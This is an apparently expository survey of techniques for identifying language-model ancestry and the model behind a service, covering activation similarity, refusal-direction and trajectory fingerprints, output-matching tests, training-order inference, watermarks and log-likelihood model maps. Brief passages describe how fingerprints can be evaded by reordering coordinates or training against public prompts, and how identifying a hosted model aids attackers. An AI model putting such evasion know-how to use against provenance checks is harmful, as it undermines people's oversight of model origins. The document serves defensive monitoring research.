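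Reordering or rotating the coordinates leaves CKA unchanged, as does multiplying all the activations by one constant. Stretching a single coordinate does change it.

### REEF

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to test whether a suspect model was derived from a source model. It runs 200 TruthfulQA samples through both models, usually compares their activations at layer 18, and treats a high CKA score as evidence of derivation. With Llama 2 7B as the source, derivatives averaged 0.997 at that layer, while unrelated models such as Mistral 7B averaged 0.222.

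The scores stayed high after large changes to the models. Six fine-tuned descendants all scored at least 0.994, including the heavily retrained Llemma. Pruned descendants with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights scored between 0.928 and 0.999, although their layers are narrower than Llama 2's. A model merged from three parents with the same architecture scored between 0.937 and 0.964 against each of them.

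Much of REEF's apparent advantage over comparing weights seems to come from a poorly calculated baseline. Zhang and colleagues present REEF as far more robust, and report a cosine similarity of only 0.01 between the weights of Llama 2 and Llemma. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) lined up the corresponding weights first and got 0.51 for the same pair. For WizardMath, another Llama 2 descendant, they got 0.9996, compared with 0.025 from Zhang and colleagues.

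Another of REEF's reported successes is doubtful. FuseLLM combines Llama 2 with two separately trained models, OpenLLaMA and MPT, using their output distributions instead of their weights. It scored 0.9996 against Llama 2, 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. Because CKA is a cosine, a score of 0.9996 puts the tables of FuseLLM and Llama 2 less than two degrees apart, so the two models must score nearly the same against any third model. If all the scores come from the same questions and layer, Llama 2 would score between 0.65 and 0.69 against OpenLLaMA, which is not its parent. The 0.67 is therefore not evidence that FuseLLM inherited anything from OpenLLaMA.

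### High scores between unrelated models

Later tests found many such scores. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models on five sets of texts, and the highest REEF score was 0.68, on the SST2 set. Tang and colleagues ran a larger test on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. REEF scores averaged 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated pairs. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the threshold Tang and colleagues took from earlier work, so the false-positive rate was 100%.

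Part of the problem is that CKA itself is biased. Suppose the activations of two models are pure noise, with n texts and d coordinates. In each model's table of similarities between texts, the diagonal entries, which compare a text with itself, are about d, while the other entries are only about √d in size. The diagonals agree for any two models, which pushes CKA up to about d/(d + n). For 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates this is 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues measured. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

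The correction helps much less with real models, probably because their activations vary mainly along a few directions. In a pool of 14 models, it lowered the average score for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646. One small Qwen3 base model still scored higher against a Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than against its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

Shared architecture explains only part of the remaining similarity. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in seven unrelated pretrained models with random numbers, the average corrected score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training had therefore made the models more alike.

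REEF is better at ranking candidate parents than at applying a fixed threshold. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first for 15 of 22 suspect models and among the top three for 21. That study also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is not part of the CKA formula. If a few very large coordinates dominate the tables, this rescaling could change the scores a lot, and it might explain why different teams get such different results from REEF.

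### Do separately trained models grow alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' internal representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between image models and language models. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, similar activations will become weaker evidence of shared ancestry as models improve.

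Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested the claim on 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between CKA similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a second measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. More capable models therefore increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found that alignment weakens as the required match gets stricter.

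These results don't contradict the high scores that Tang and colleagues found. Gröger and colleagues tested whether vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable, while Tang and colleagues measured how similar language models are to each other when they read the same questions.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tested how much separately trained language models have in common. They used four transformers from four organisations and Mamba, which processes text by a different mechanism. All five were small, with one to two billion weights. For each ordered pair, the researchers used 128 short texts to fit a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. They then mapped the activations for 32 new texts and checked whether each result was closest to the other model's activations for the same text.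 The maps were right 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing, and the most accurate map linked Mamba to a transformer.

A stricter version compressed each model's activations to 100 dimensions, then allowed only a rotation to map them into a space shared by all five models. Accuracy was between 77% and 99%. Near-perfect translation between two models' activations therefore doesn't show that the models share an ancestor.

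The correspondence is weaker in the middle layers, where the shared space was right only 26% to 40% of the time. REEF uses layer 18, a middle layer in Llama 2 7B, so the final-layer result doesn't directly explain its false positives. The shared space also worked poorly for mathematical notation. Some of the agreement between models may be superficial. When the researchers sorted their texts into random groups, the similarities between groups still correlated across models (0.63). The researchers attribute this to features such as word length and rarity.

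### Fingerprints from refusal directions

CKA doesn't depend on the coordinate system of the activations, so reordering the coordinates doesn't affect it. But a child model inherits its parent's coordinate system and an unrelated model doesn't, so CKA also discards good evidence of descent.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, keep that evidence. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and average the activations for each group at every layer. The refusal direction at a layer is

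r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖,

where μ is the average activation for a group. The fingerprint is the average of these directions over the middle 90% of the layers, rescaled to length 1. The similarity of two models is the cosine of their fingerprints, compared coordinate by coordinate.

The method matched all 76 derivatives in a test to the right one of six base families. The test was probably easy, since REEF also got every answer right on a set of 48 derivatives. The scores are more informative. Quantised copies scored at least 0.966 against their base, and merged models averaged between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the base. The highest score among 28 unrelated pairs was 0.031, close to the 0.016 or so that chance alone typically gives in 4,096 dimensions, even though all the models learned to refuse similar requests.

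Other contrasts between prompts, such as English versus French, might identify families just as well, because the method relies on inherited coordinates. The refusal contrast matters more for detecting tampering. Two variants with their refusals removed scored 0.47 and 0.50, but a pruned model scored even lower against its relatives, at about 0.3, so a low score alone doesn't show that someone removed the safety training.

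The reliance on coordinates is also a weakness, because anyone can reorder them throughout a model without changing its outputs, and doing so should bring the score close to zero. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they have not tested deliberate attacks on the fingerprint.

### Fingerprints from the path through the layers

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, needs no matching coordinates. It measures how each layer changes the activations on their way through the model. If h₀ is the initial activation for a prompt's last token and hₗ is the activation after l layers, TrFP records three numbers for each layer:

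- the size of the layer's change relative to its input, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- how much that relative size differs from the previous layer's
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖.

Suppose a two-number activation starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) after the first layer, and moves to (6, 0) after the second. The first layer's input and change both have length 5, so the change's relative size is 1. The second layer's input has length 10 and its change has length 8, so the relative size drops by 0.2 to 0.8. After both layers, the activation is a distance of 5 from where it started, because the second change partly cancels the first. Reordering or rotating the coordinates doesn't change any of these lengths.

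For each layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all 200 prompts, which removes the pattern they share. It rescales the three measures, pairs layers at the same relative depth in the two models, and averages the cosine similarities.

TrFP correctly classified all 770 pairs in the test where REEF flagged every unrelated pair. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs 0.248. The unrelated pairs included Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion weights, which probably had similar data and training because they share a developer. Fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.999, and pruned ones at least 0.88. Merged models are harder to recognise and averaged 0.81 against their parents.

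A TrFP fingerprint of Llama 2 7B takes about 77 kilobytes. At that size, fingerprints for all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would fit on one ordinary hard drive, but producing them would require running every model on 200 prompts.

The prompts have to stay secret, because a public registry that published them would be easy to evade. When Tang and colleagues trained models to evade the test, similarity fell towards −1 on the attackers' own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the private ones. So far the evidence for TrFP comes from its inventors and covers seven model families.

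### Separating shared origin from shared subject matter

The cleanest way to rule out shared subject matter is to use inputs that have none, such as random token sequences. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed such sequences to untrained models and found that the starting weights alone produce strong preferences for particular next tokens. One model with 1.2 billion weights gave the same next token for 10.2% of the sequences, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The same architecture favoured a different token when it had different starting weights.

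Traces of these preferences survive training. Li and colleagues' test, SeedPrint, feeds random inputs to two models and finds the output coordinates with the highest average values in both. It then checks whether those coordinates rise and fall together more than they would in unrelated models. Li and colleagues report that SeedPrint can distinguish models that differ only in their random starting weights, even after extensive training. Such pairs are the hardest case for any measure of ancestry. Tang and colleagues did not test TrFP on any such pair, so TrFP, like Trace, may partly detect a common recipe.

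If nobody has tried to disguise a model, refusal directions and SeedPrint best separate origin from subject matter, because both rely on coordinates that only related models share. If someone has reordered the coordinates, TrFP is the most promising of these methods. CKA is better suited to shortlisting possible parents, which an examiner can then check against the weights. Like weight distances, the scores from CKA, refusal directions and TrFP are symmetric, so they don't show which model is the parent and which is the child.

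## Can related models be recognised from their outputs alone?

The methods described so far all need the model's file, so outsiders can't use them to learn whether a hosted service runs on a descendant of a flawed open-weight model. Comparing weights also can't link a distilled student model to its teacher. In both cases, an examiner has to compare the models' outputs instead.

Before choosing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return only the chosen text, while others also report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which gives an examiner more evidence per query.

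### Counting matching next tokens

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether a suspect model derives from a candidate parent. The test sends both models the same short random prompts and compares only the first token of each reply. The prompts must have no obvious next word. Almost any model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so a match on that prompt would not suggest that the two models are related.

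The agreement between the two models over T prompts is

μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. This number means little by itself, because unrelated models often agree too. The examiner therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which have similar abilities to f but can't be ancestors of g. If g descends from f, it should agree with f more often than with any control.

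A standard z-test compares f's agreement rate with each control's, giving one p-value per control. More comparisons make a low p-value by chance more likely, so the method applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be no higher than 0.05/(m − k + 1). The examiner reports a match only if every comparison passes.

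Suppose a suspect agrees with its candidate parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 540, 500 and 450. The largest of the three p-values is about 0.00015, far below the strictest limit of 0.0167, so the test reports a match. If the closest control had agreed on 600 prompts, its p-value would be 0.18 and the test would not report a match. But if the examiner had used 10,000 prompts and found the same agreement rates of 62% and 60%, the p-value would fall to 0.002 and the test would report a match. With enough prompts, any small difference in agreement becomes statistically significant, whether or not it comes from descent.

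Nikolić and colleagues tested two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 derivatives of ten base models and the other with 383 derivatives of 57 smaller ones. Without knowing a derivative's parent in advance, the examiner picked the model that agreed with it most and tested that model against all the others. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. On the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

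More prompts could not have raised recall much further, because the method can identify only the model with the highest agreement as the parent. That model was the true parent for only 93% of derivatives in one collection and 89% in the other. However, 500 prompts chosen because the known models disagreed on them most worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

The choice of controls matters much more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the first collection and below 10% on the second, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two medical models may agree because both are medical, and comparing them with a general-purpose control doesn't reveal this. The 5% error limit accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts, and no formula accounts for badly chosen controls.

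### Reading the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false match of this kind between two models from Pythia, a family of research models with published training data. The two models, each with 1.4 billion weights, were trained separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. On prompts from the Pile, they agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, while the first model and one of its own fine-tuned descendants agreed on only 77.1%. The token-matching test gave the separately trained pair a p-value of about 0.00001, which would count as strong evidence of descent.

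One test checks for traces of the random order in which a model saw its training data, because two models are very unlikely to share that order by accident. Language models remember recent training examples better than old ones, but later training doesn't completely erase the old ones. A model therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in its training, and models derived from it inherit this tendency.

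The examiner takes n texts from the base model's training data, notes the step tᵢ at which the model saw each text xᵢ, and obtains the probability p(xᵢ) that the suspect gives to it. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the examiner divides by the probability p₀(xᵢ) from an independent reference model. The test statistic is

ρ = the rank correlation between log(p(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)) and tᵢ.

If the developer shuffled the data at random, a suspect model that was not derived from that training run can correlate with the order only by chance, even if it learned from exactly the same texts. A standard formula, t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), converts the correlation into a p-value. The real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 gives t = 0.3 over 1,000 texts, which is no evidence, but t = 10 over a million texts, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

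For more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The two Pythia models for which the token-matching test had given a wrong result showed no significant link to each other's training order. A widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was documented as trained on the data without duplicates, but the test indicated that it was almost certainly trained on the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

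This reliability depends on the base model's developer having shuffled the data and kept a record of the order. Developers who do so can run the test privately. Anyone else, including an outside monitor, can run or check it only if the developer discloses at least part of the record. Many won't, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

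The test also needs many queries. The Pythia experiments used 100,000 text passages per suspect, and most OLMo experiments used a million. The researchers estimate that testing a commercial service would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. If a service returns only text, the examiner can check whether the next token it produces matches the one in the original passage. This method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model, using three million prompts with one reply to each.

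Sometimes an examiner has only text that somebody else has posted and cannot query the model. One version of the test checks which parts of the training data share phrases with the text. It needed more than a million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.025, even for an unaltered model. Another version makes copies of the base model by repeating the last part of its training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more likely under the original than under the copies. For an OLMo 2 model with seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, but results varied widely between trials. In experiments on very small models, fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data greatly weakened this version.

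### Identifying the model behind a service

An examiner may only want to know which of several known models a service is running. Asking the service is unreliable because models can give the wrong name. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind.

LLMmap identifies the model behind a service by sending it eight fixed queries and passing the replies to a trained classifier. Good queries get different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model under different instructions and settings. Questions about a model's training can work even if the answer is invented, because different models tend to invent different answers. The classifier identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, including versions of Phi-3-medium that differed in how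 much text they could process at once. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap as a security tool but acknowledge that attackers can use it too. Once attackers know that a service runs an open-weight model, they can download a copy and develop attacks on it privately.

Recognising a known model is much easier than recognising its relatives. LLMmap can also produce a fingerprint for a model outside its list, and *Beyond QA Matching* used these fingerprints to search for the parents of suspect models. The true parent ranked first for only 5 of 22 suspects, compared with 15 when using REEF, which needs the models' activations.

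*READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) identifies models from ordinary traffic, without sending its own queries. It feeds each prompt and reply to a separate open-weight model and records the activations as that model processes the reply. The fingerprint combines the average activation with a measure of how the activations drift from the start of the reply to the end. A classifier, trained on labelled replies from every candidate model, uses the fingerprint to estimate the probability that each candidate wrote the reply.

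A single reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but the evidence multiplies across independent replies. If each reply favours model A over model B by 5 to 3, ten independent replies favour A by (5/3)¹⁰, about 165 to 1. With 100 candidate models, READER identified the correct one 50.4% of the time from one reply and 96.2% of the time from 100 replies. With 100 replies, it made 19 errors in 500 decisions, each time choosing another model from the correct family.

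These figures apply to long replies about software work, the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Accuracy from 100 replies fell to 15.9% when the researchers cut the replies to 32 tokens, and was 33.0% on mathematics questions. READER also has no "none of these" option, so if a service runs a model outside the list, READER will still return one of the 100 candidates.

### Shared mistakes and shared word lists

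Services usually wrap each message in a chat template, which adds markers around the user's words and often hidden instructions. A base model tested on plain text and a closely related model tested through a service's template may therefore produce different first tokens. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions, which depend less on wording.

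One method selects 40 questions for each source model from a pool of 3,000. For each question, the source model must choose a wrong answer by a clear margin and still choose it when the options are reordered. An unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. Many good models share correct answers, so shared mistakes are better evidence of descent. Textual scholars reason similarly when they use inherited variants to infer which manuscript was copied from which.

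Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen3 model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. In the full test, the examiner asks each question four times with the options rotated, so a suspect model receives 160 queries, plus some beforehand to find a prompt format it can handle.

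Stemma found 87.8% of 98 related pairs, with a false-positive rate of 1% on 672 unrelated pairs. It found 93.5% in a second test that varied the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the use of retrieved documents. Tang and colleagues' TrFP, which uses activations, made no mistakes on a test with the same numbers of pairs, so using text alone is probably somewhat less accurate.

The paper's comparison of Stemma with older methods depends partly on prompt format. The token-matching test got an AUC of only 0.556, close to guessing, but many of the pairs used plain prompts for the source model and a chat template for the suspect. When both models received plain prompts, its AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate (89.8%, against 81.6% for the best older method). Token matching therefore works well if the examiner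 controls the prompt format, which a hosted chat service seldom allows. One weakness of Stemma is that its questions come from MMLU, a public exam-style test, so a provider could train a model to answer them differently.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compare the next tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability. They give two models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and list each model's top 20 next tokens. The similarity for one text is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two lists of 20 with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers also compare lists from different texts to measure how much overlap comes from common words alone, and subtract that amount.

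The main version reads these lists from a layer near the end of the network, which requires the weights. The final output works at least as well. Across 32 models, it distinguished same-family pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.90, or 0.87 with only the top five tokens, so a service that reports its five most likely tokens would be enough. On a subset of 26 models, the final-output version scored 0.94, against 0.77 for a similarity measure based on PhyloLM, an earlier method that builds family trees from outputs.

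| Method | What it can establish | What the examiner needs | Queries to the suspect | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | likely parent | first token of each reply; suitable controls | 3,000, or 500 selected | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Training order | link to one training run | token probabilities, or many replies; the developer's data order | 100,000 or more | p ≤ 10⁻⁸ for most fine-tuned models |
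| LLMmap | which of 42 known models | text | 8 | over 95% correct |
| Stemma | relation to one source | text; the source's token probabilities | 160, plus setup | 87.8% recall at 1% false positives |
| TokenPrint | likely family | top five tokens or more | 250 | AUC 0.87 to 0.90 |
| READER | which of 100 known models | text from ordinary use; labelled replies from every candidate | none; 100 observed replies | 96.2% correct |

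The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. For a text-only service suspected of running a particular open-weight model, Stemma currently has the best evidence. If the base developer cooperates, the training-order test gives much stronger proof.

### Distillation and shared training data

A student model may pick up its teacher's phrasing, mistakes and tendency to pick certain words over other likely ones, and its outputs may even give the teacher's name as its own. Several models in Pasquini and colleagues' list identified themselves as ChatGPT, which suggests that their training text included ChatGPT conversations. But such conversations are common on the web, so the name alone doesn't show that anyone distilled ChatGPT on purpose.

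Wu and colleagues looked for traces of a teacher in models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from its reasoning model R1. They queried DeepSeek-V3, whose base version DeepSeek had used to build R1, and measured how often 13 smaller models agreed with its most common first token. R1's students agreed on 77% to 85% of the prompts. Of the models not among these students, two Qwen3 models agreed on 86% and the Chinese model InternLM on 85%. When the researchers randomly shuffled which models were labelled as students, the two groups differed by at least as much as in the real data 13% of the time, so the experiment did not distinguish the students as a group.

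A comparison within one family did show a difference. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of the prompts, and the student that DeepSeek made from it agreed on 79%. The increase is consistent with distillation, but it comes from a single pair. Fine-tuning Llama on another model's answers might also have raised agreement, and the experiment did not include that control. The comparison also requires knowing the student's base model, so it cannot be made for a student trained from scratch.

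In the main TokenPrint comparison, the students resembled their base models much more than each other. For all five, the true base was one of the two most similar candidates. The student based on Llama had a similarity of 0.24 to its closest fellow student, which was based on Qwen, barely above the average of 0.22 for models with no documented relationship.

Shared training data made models' outputs much more similar than a shared teacher did. The next table gives the average similarity for each kind of pair, after subtracting the overlap due to common words.

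| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

The first row compares Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights. They were at least as similar to each other as fine-tuned models are to their bases, though each row has only three pairs. Models that other organisations trained on the Pile also closely resembled Pythia, including one with a different architecture and one that divides text into different tokens. The resemblance appeared within the first 1% of training, when the models could answer almost none of the factual questions, so similar knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

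The order of the training data barely affected these scores (0.463 for the same order and 0.462 for a different one). The training-order test responds only to that order, so it can tell apart models that merely learned from the same texts. It might also detect some students, because a student's behaviour depends on the teacher's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models but no students, so it is not yet known whether enough of the signal survives distillation.

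High similarity between two models' outputs could therefore mean shared weights, distillation or shared public data. Shared data will probably become a more common explanation as web pages fill with text from popular models, since developers who collect those pages train partly on the models' answers without querying them. Wu and colleagues recommend their method only for narrowing the list of candidates. They also point to dedicated distillation detectors, which test one teacher and student instead of searching a whole population.

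The developer of a teacher model can get clearer evidence by watermarking it before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model so that its conclusions in one subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, follow secret patterns of meaning that survive rewording. The owner later asks a suspect model 100 ordinary questions on that subject and claims a match if more than 22 answers contain a pattern. At this threshold, an unmarked model should match less than once in 1,000 tests. A student model matched even when only 5% of its training examples came from the marked subject. The watermark can't show whether someone copied the teacher's weights or only trained on its answers, because both kinds of descendant inherit it.

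## How are hundreds of models placed on one map?

Comparing 1,018 models with pairwise tests takes 517,653 tests, one for each pair. A model map needs only 1,018 measurements, one per model, because simple arithmetic on the models' coordinates then gives the distance between any two. Adding another model takes one more measurement, however many models are already on the map.

Most existing maps are based on models' behaviour. Like other comparisons of outputs, they can place unrelated models close together if their training data is similar. They are therefore more useful for choosing which models to test for shared lineage than as a substitute for that test.

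### Scoring every model on the same texts

In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) mapped 1,018 language models. They cut part of the Pile into pieces of about 1,000 bytes, roughly a paragraph each, and picked 10,000 at random. They then calculated the probability each model assigned to each piece, which didn't require the models to generate any text. A thousand of the models were popular entries on a public leaderboard, with 1 to 13 billion weights, and the other 18 came from DeepSeek.

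The probability of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each given the tokens before it. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is therefore a sum:

ℓᵢ(x) = Σₜ log pᵢ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where i is the model. Because the sum covers the whole text, the method can compare models that divide text into different tokens.

The results form a table with one row per model and one column per text. Oyama and colleagues "double-center" it by subtracting each row's average from that row and then each column's average from that column. Subtracting the row averages removes any general tendency of a model to give high or low probabilities. Subtracting the column averages removes differences in how predictable the texts are. This second step doesn't change the distances between models, because it subtracts the same number from every model's value for a given text. The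 finished row qᵢ holds the coordinates of model i.

Distances between these coordinates approximate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) is the average of ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) over texts that model i generates. It equals the average extra length needed to store those texts with a compression scheme designed for model j instead of model i.

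Nobody can average over every possible text, but there is a shortcut for similar models. Let r(x) = ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x), so that pⱼ(x) = pᵢ(x)e^(−r(x)). Model j's probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of e^(−r) over model i's texts must also be 1. For small r, e^(−r) is close to 1 − r + r²/2, and this average can equal 1 only if

average of r ≈ ½ × average of r².

The left side is the KL divergence. The average of r is much smaller than r itself, so the average of r² is almost equal to the variance of r. Twice the divergence is therefore approximately the variance of r.

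If both models are also close to the distribution that produced the 10,000 texts, the variance over those texts is a good estimate. The coordinates give this variance directly, because the first centring step has already subtracted the averages. With N texts,

2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N.

Here are two invented models and three texts:

| Text | Log-likelihood, model A | Log-likelihood, model B | Difference |
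|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −500 | −510 | 10 |
| 2 | −610 | −600 | −10 |
| 3 | −700 | −700 | 0 |

The average difference is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or 66.7, so the divergence is half that, about 33 nats per text. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) For texts of 972 bytes, the average length in the experiment, this is about 0.05 bits per byte. A third model that scored 20 lower than model A on every text would have the same coordinates as A, because centring removes a uniform gap. The published pictures use the uncentred numbers, which preserve that gap.

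The approximation assumes small differences, so a very large distance shows that two models are far apart but doesn't give a reliable value for the KL divergence. Because the exact divergence is too hard to compute, Oyama and colleagues compared the distances with a second estimate of it and found a correlation of 0.90 among 287 models that share Llama 2's tokens. The true divergence depends on which model comes first, but the approximation is symmetric, so the map can't show which of two models is the parent.

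### What a distance on the map means

Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama-3-8B have "Llama-3" or "llama3" in their names. The closest is a re-upload of the same model, at 0.003 nats per text. A lightly fine-tuned derivative follows at 7 nats, a medical version is at 139, and the tenth neighbour is at 222. The other one, bagel-8b-v1.0, can't be traced to a base model by its name, but its distance of 110 nats makes Llama-3-8B an obvious candidate.

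Other neighbours are more misleading. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model is 245 nats from its own chat version but 131 nats from its nearest neighbour, another DeepSeek base model with a different architecture. The nearest neighbour of Google's CodeGemma-2b is a DeepSeek programming model 1,655 nats away. Every model has a nearest neighbour, even if none of its relatives is on the map, so an examiner should look at the distance as well as the ranking.

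*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured typical distances on the same 10,000 texts.

| Comparison | Typical divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random start (Pythia, 410 million weights) | about 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 |
| Model before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
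| Model before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same type, such as two Llama 2 models | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

A short distance between two models does not prove that one was derived from the other. The Pythia models in the first row share no starting weights, yet they are closer together than a typical fine-tuned model is to its base.

Quantisation also moves a model about as far as fine-tuning does, so distance alone can't distinguish a compressed copy from a retrained one. The direction of the move may help. The shifts caused by 8-bit quantisation had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.96 among nine Mistral models, compared with 0.67 among nine models chosen regardless of type. A monitor could perhaps subtract the usual quantisation shift for a family and examine what remains, but this is untested.

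Distance on the map can also differ greatly from distance between weights. Late in Pythia's training, the squared distance between a model's earlier and later weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The squared distance on the map grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would therefore increase the squared weight distance about tenfold, but the squared map distance by only about 60%. Kishino and colleagues conclude that behaviour settles early while the weights keep drifting.

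Distance in weight space and distance on the map agree better for closely related models. Oyama and colleagues averaged the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna 1.5 in different proportions to make 36 new models. These models formed a grid in weight space, which remained continuous but somewhat distorted on the map. A simple merge of closely related models should therefore land between its parents on the map.

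The 10,000 coordinates repeat much of the same information, so 42 combinations of them hold 90% of the variation among the models, and 82 hold 95%. A platform could store 42 or 82 values for each model instead of 10,000, but it might discard information that matters for safety. A rare behaviour in a few models contributes little to the total variation, so its traces could easily be in the missing 5% or 10%.

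### Choosing cheaper or more relevant texts

Scoring a model with 7 billion weights on all 10,000 texts took about ten minutes on one graphics card. If every model on Hugging Face were a language model of that size, mapping them all would take one card about 61 years. The 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads would take one card ten months, or 100 cards about three days.

Oyama, Kishino and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models*, reduced the number of texts needed by favouring those whose log-likelihoods differ more between models. A text with similar log-likelihoods across all models, after centring, does little to distinguish them. Their method picks each text with a probability proportional to the variance of its scores across models, then weights the results so that frequently picked kinds of text don't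 count too much. About 2,200 texts chosen this way gave distances between models as accurate as those from 5,000 random texts.

They also tested whether the method could add new models to an existing map. They used 898 older models to choose 2,210 of the 10,000 texts, then used those texts to place 120 newer models. The resulting map closely matched the one made with all 10,000 texts and took about a fifth of the computation per new model. However, the chosen texts are those on which the older models differ. A new model with an unusual ability or defect might differ from the others mainly on texts they left out.

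The choice of texts also determines which behaviour the map can show. For example, programming texts separate programming models more clearly. Ordinary web pages and articles may not reveal whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, because refusal is a response to a user's prompt.

In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) adapted the method to such responses. For each of 552 models, they measured log p(y|x), the log-likelihood of a fixed response y after a prompt x. The rest of the calculation stays the same, but distances between models now approximate the average divergence between their responses. A monitor could use harmful requests paired with refusals, though the experiments used general collections of instructions.

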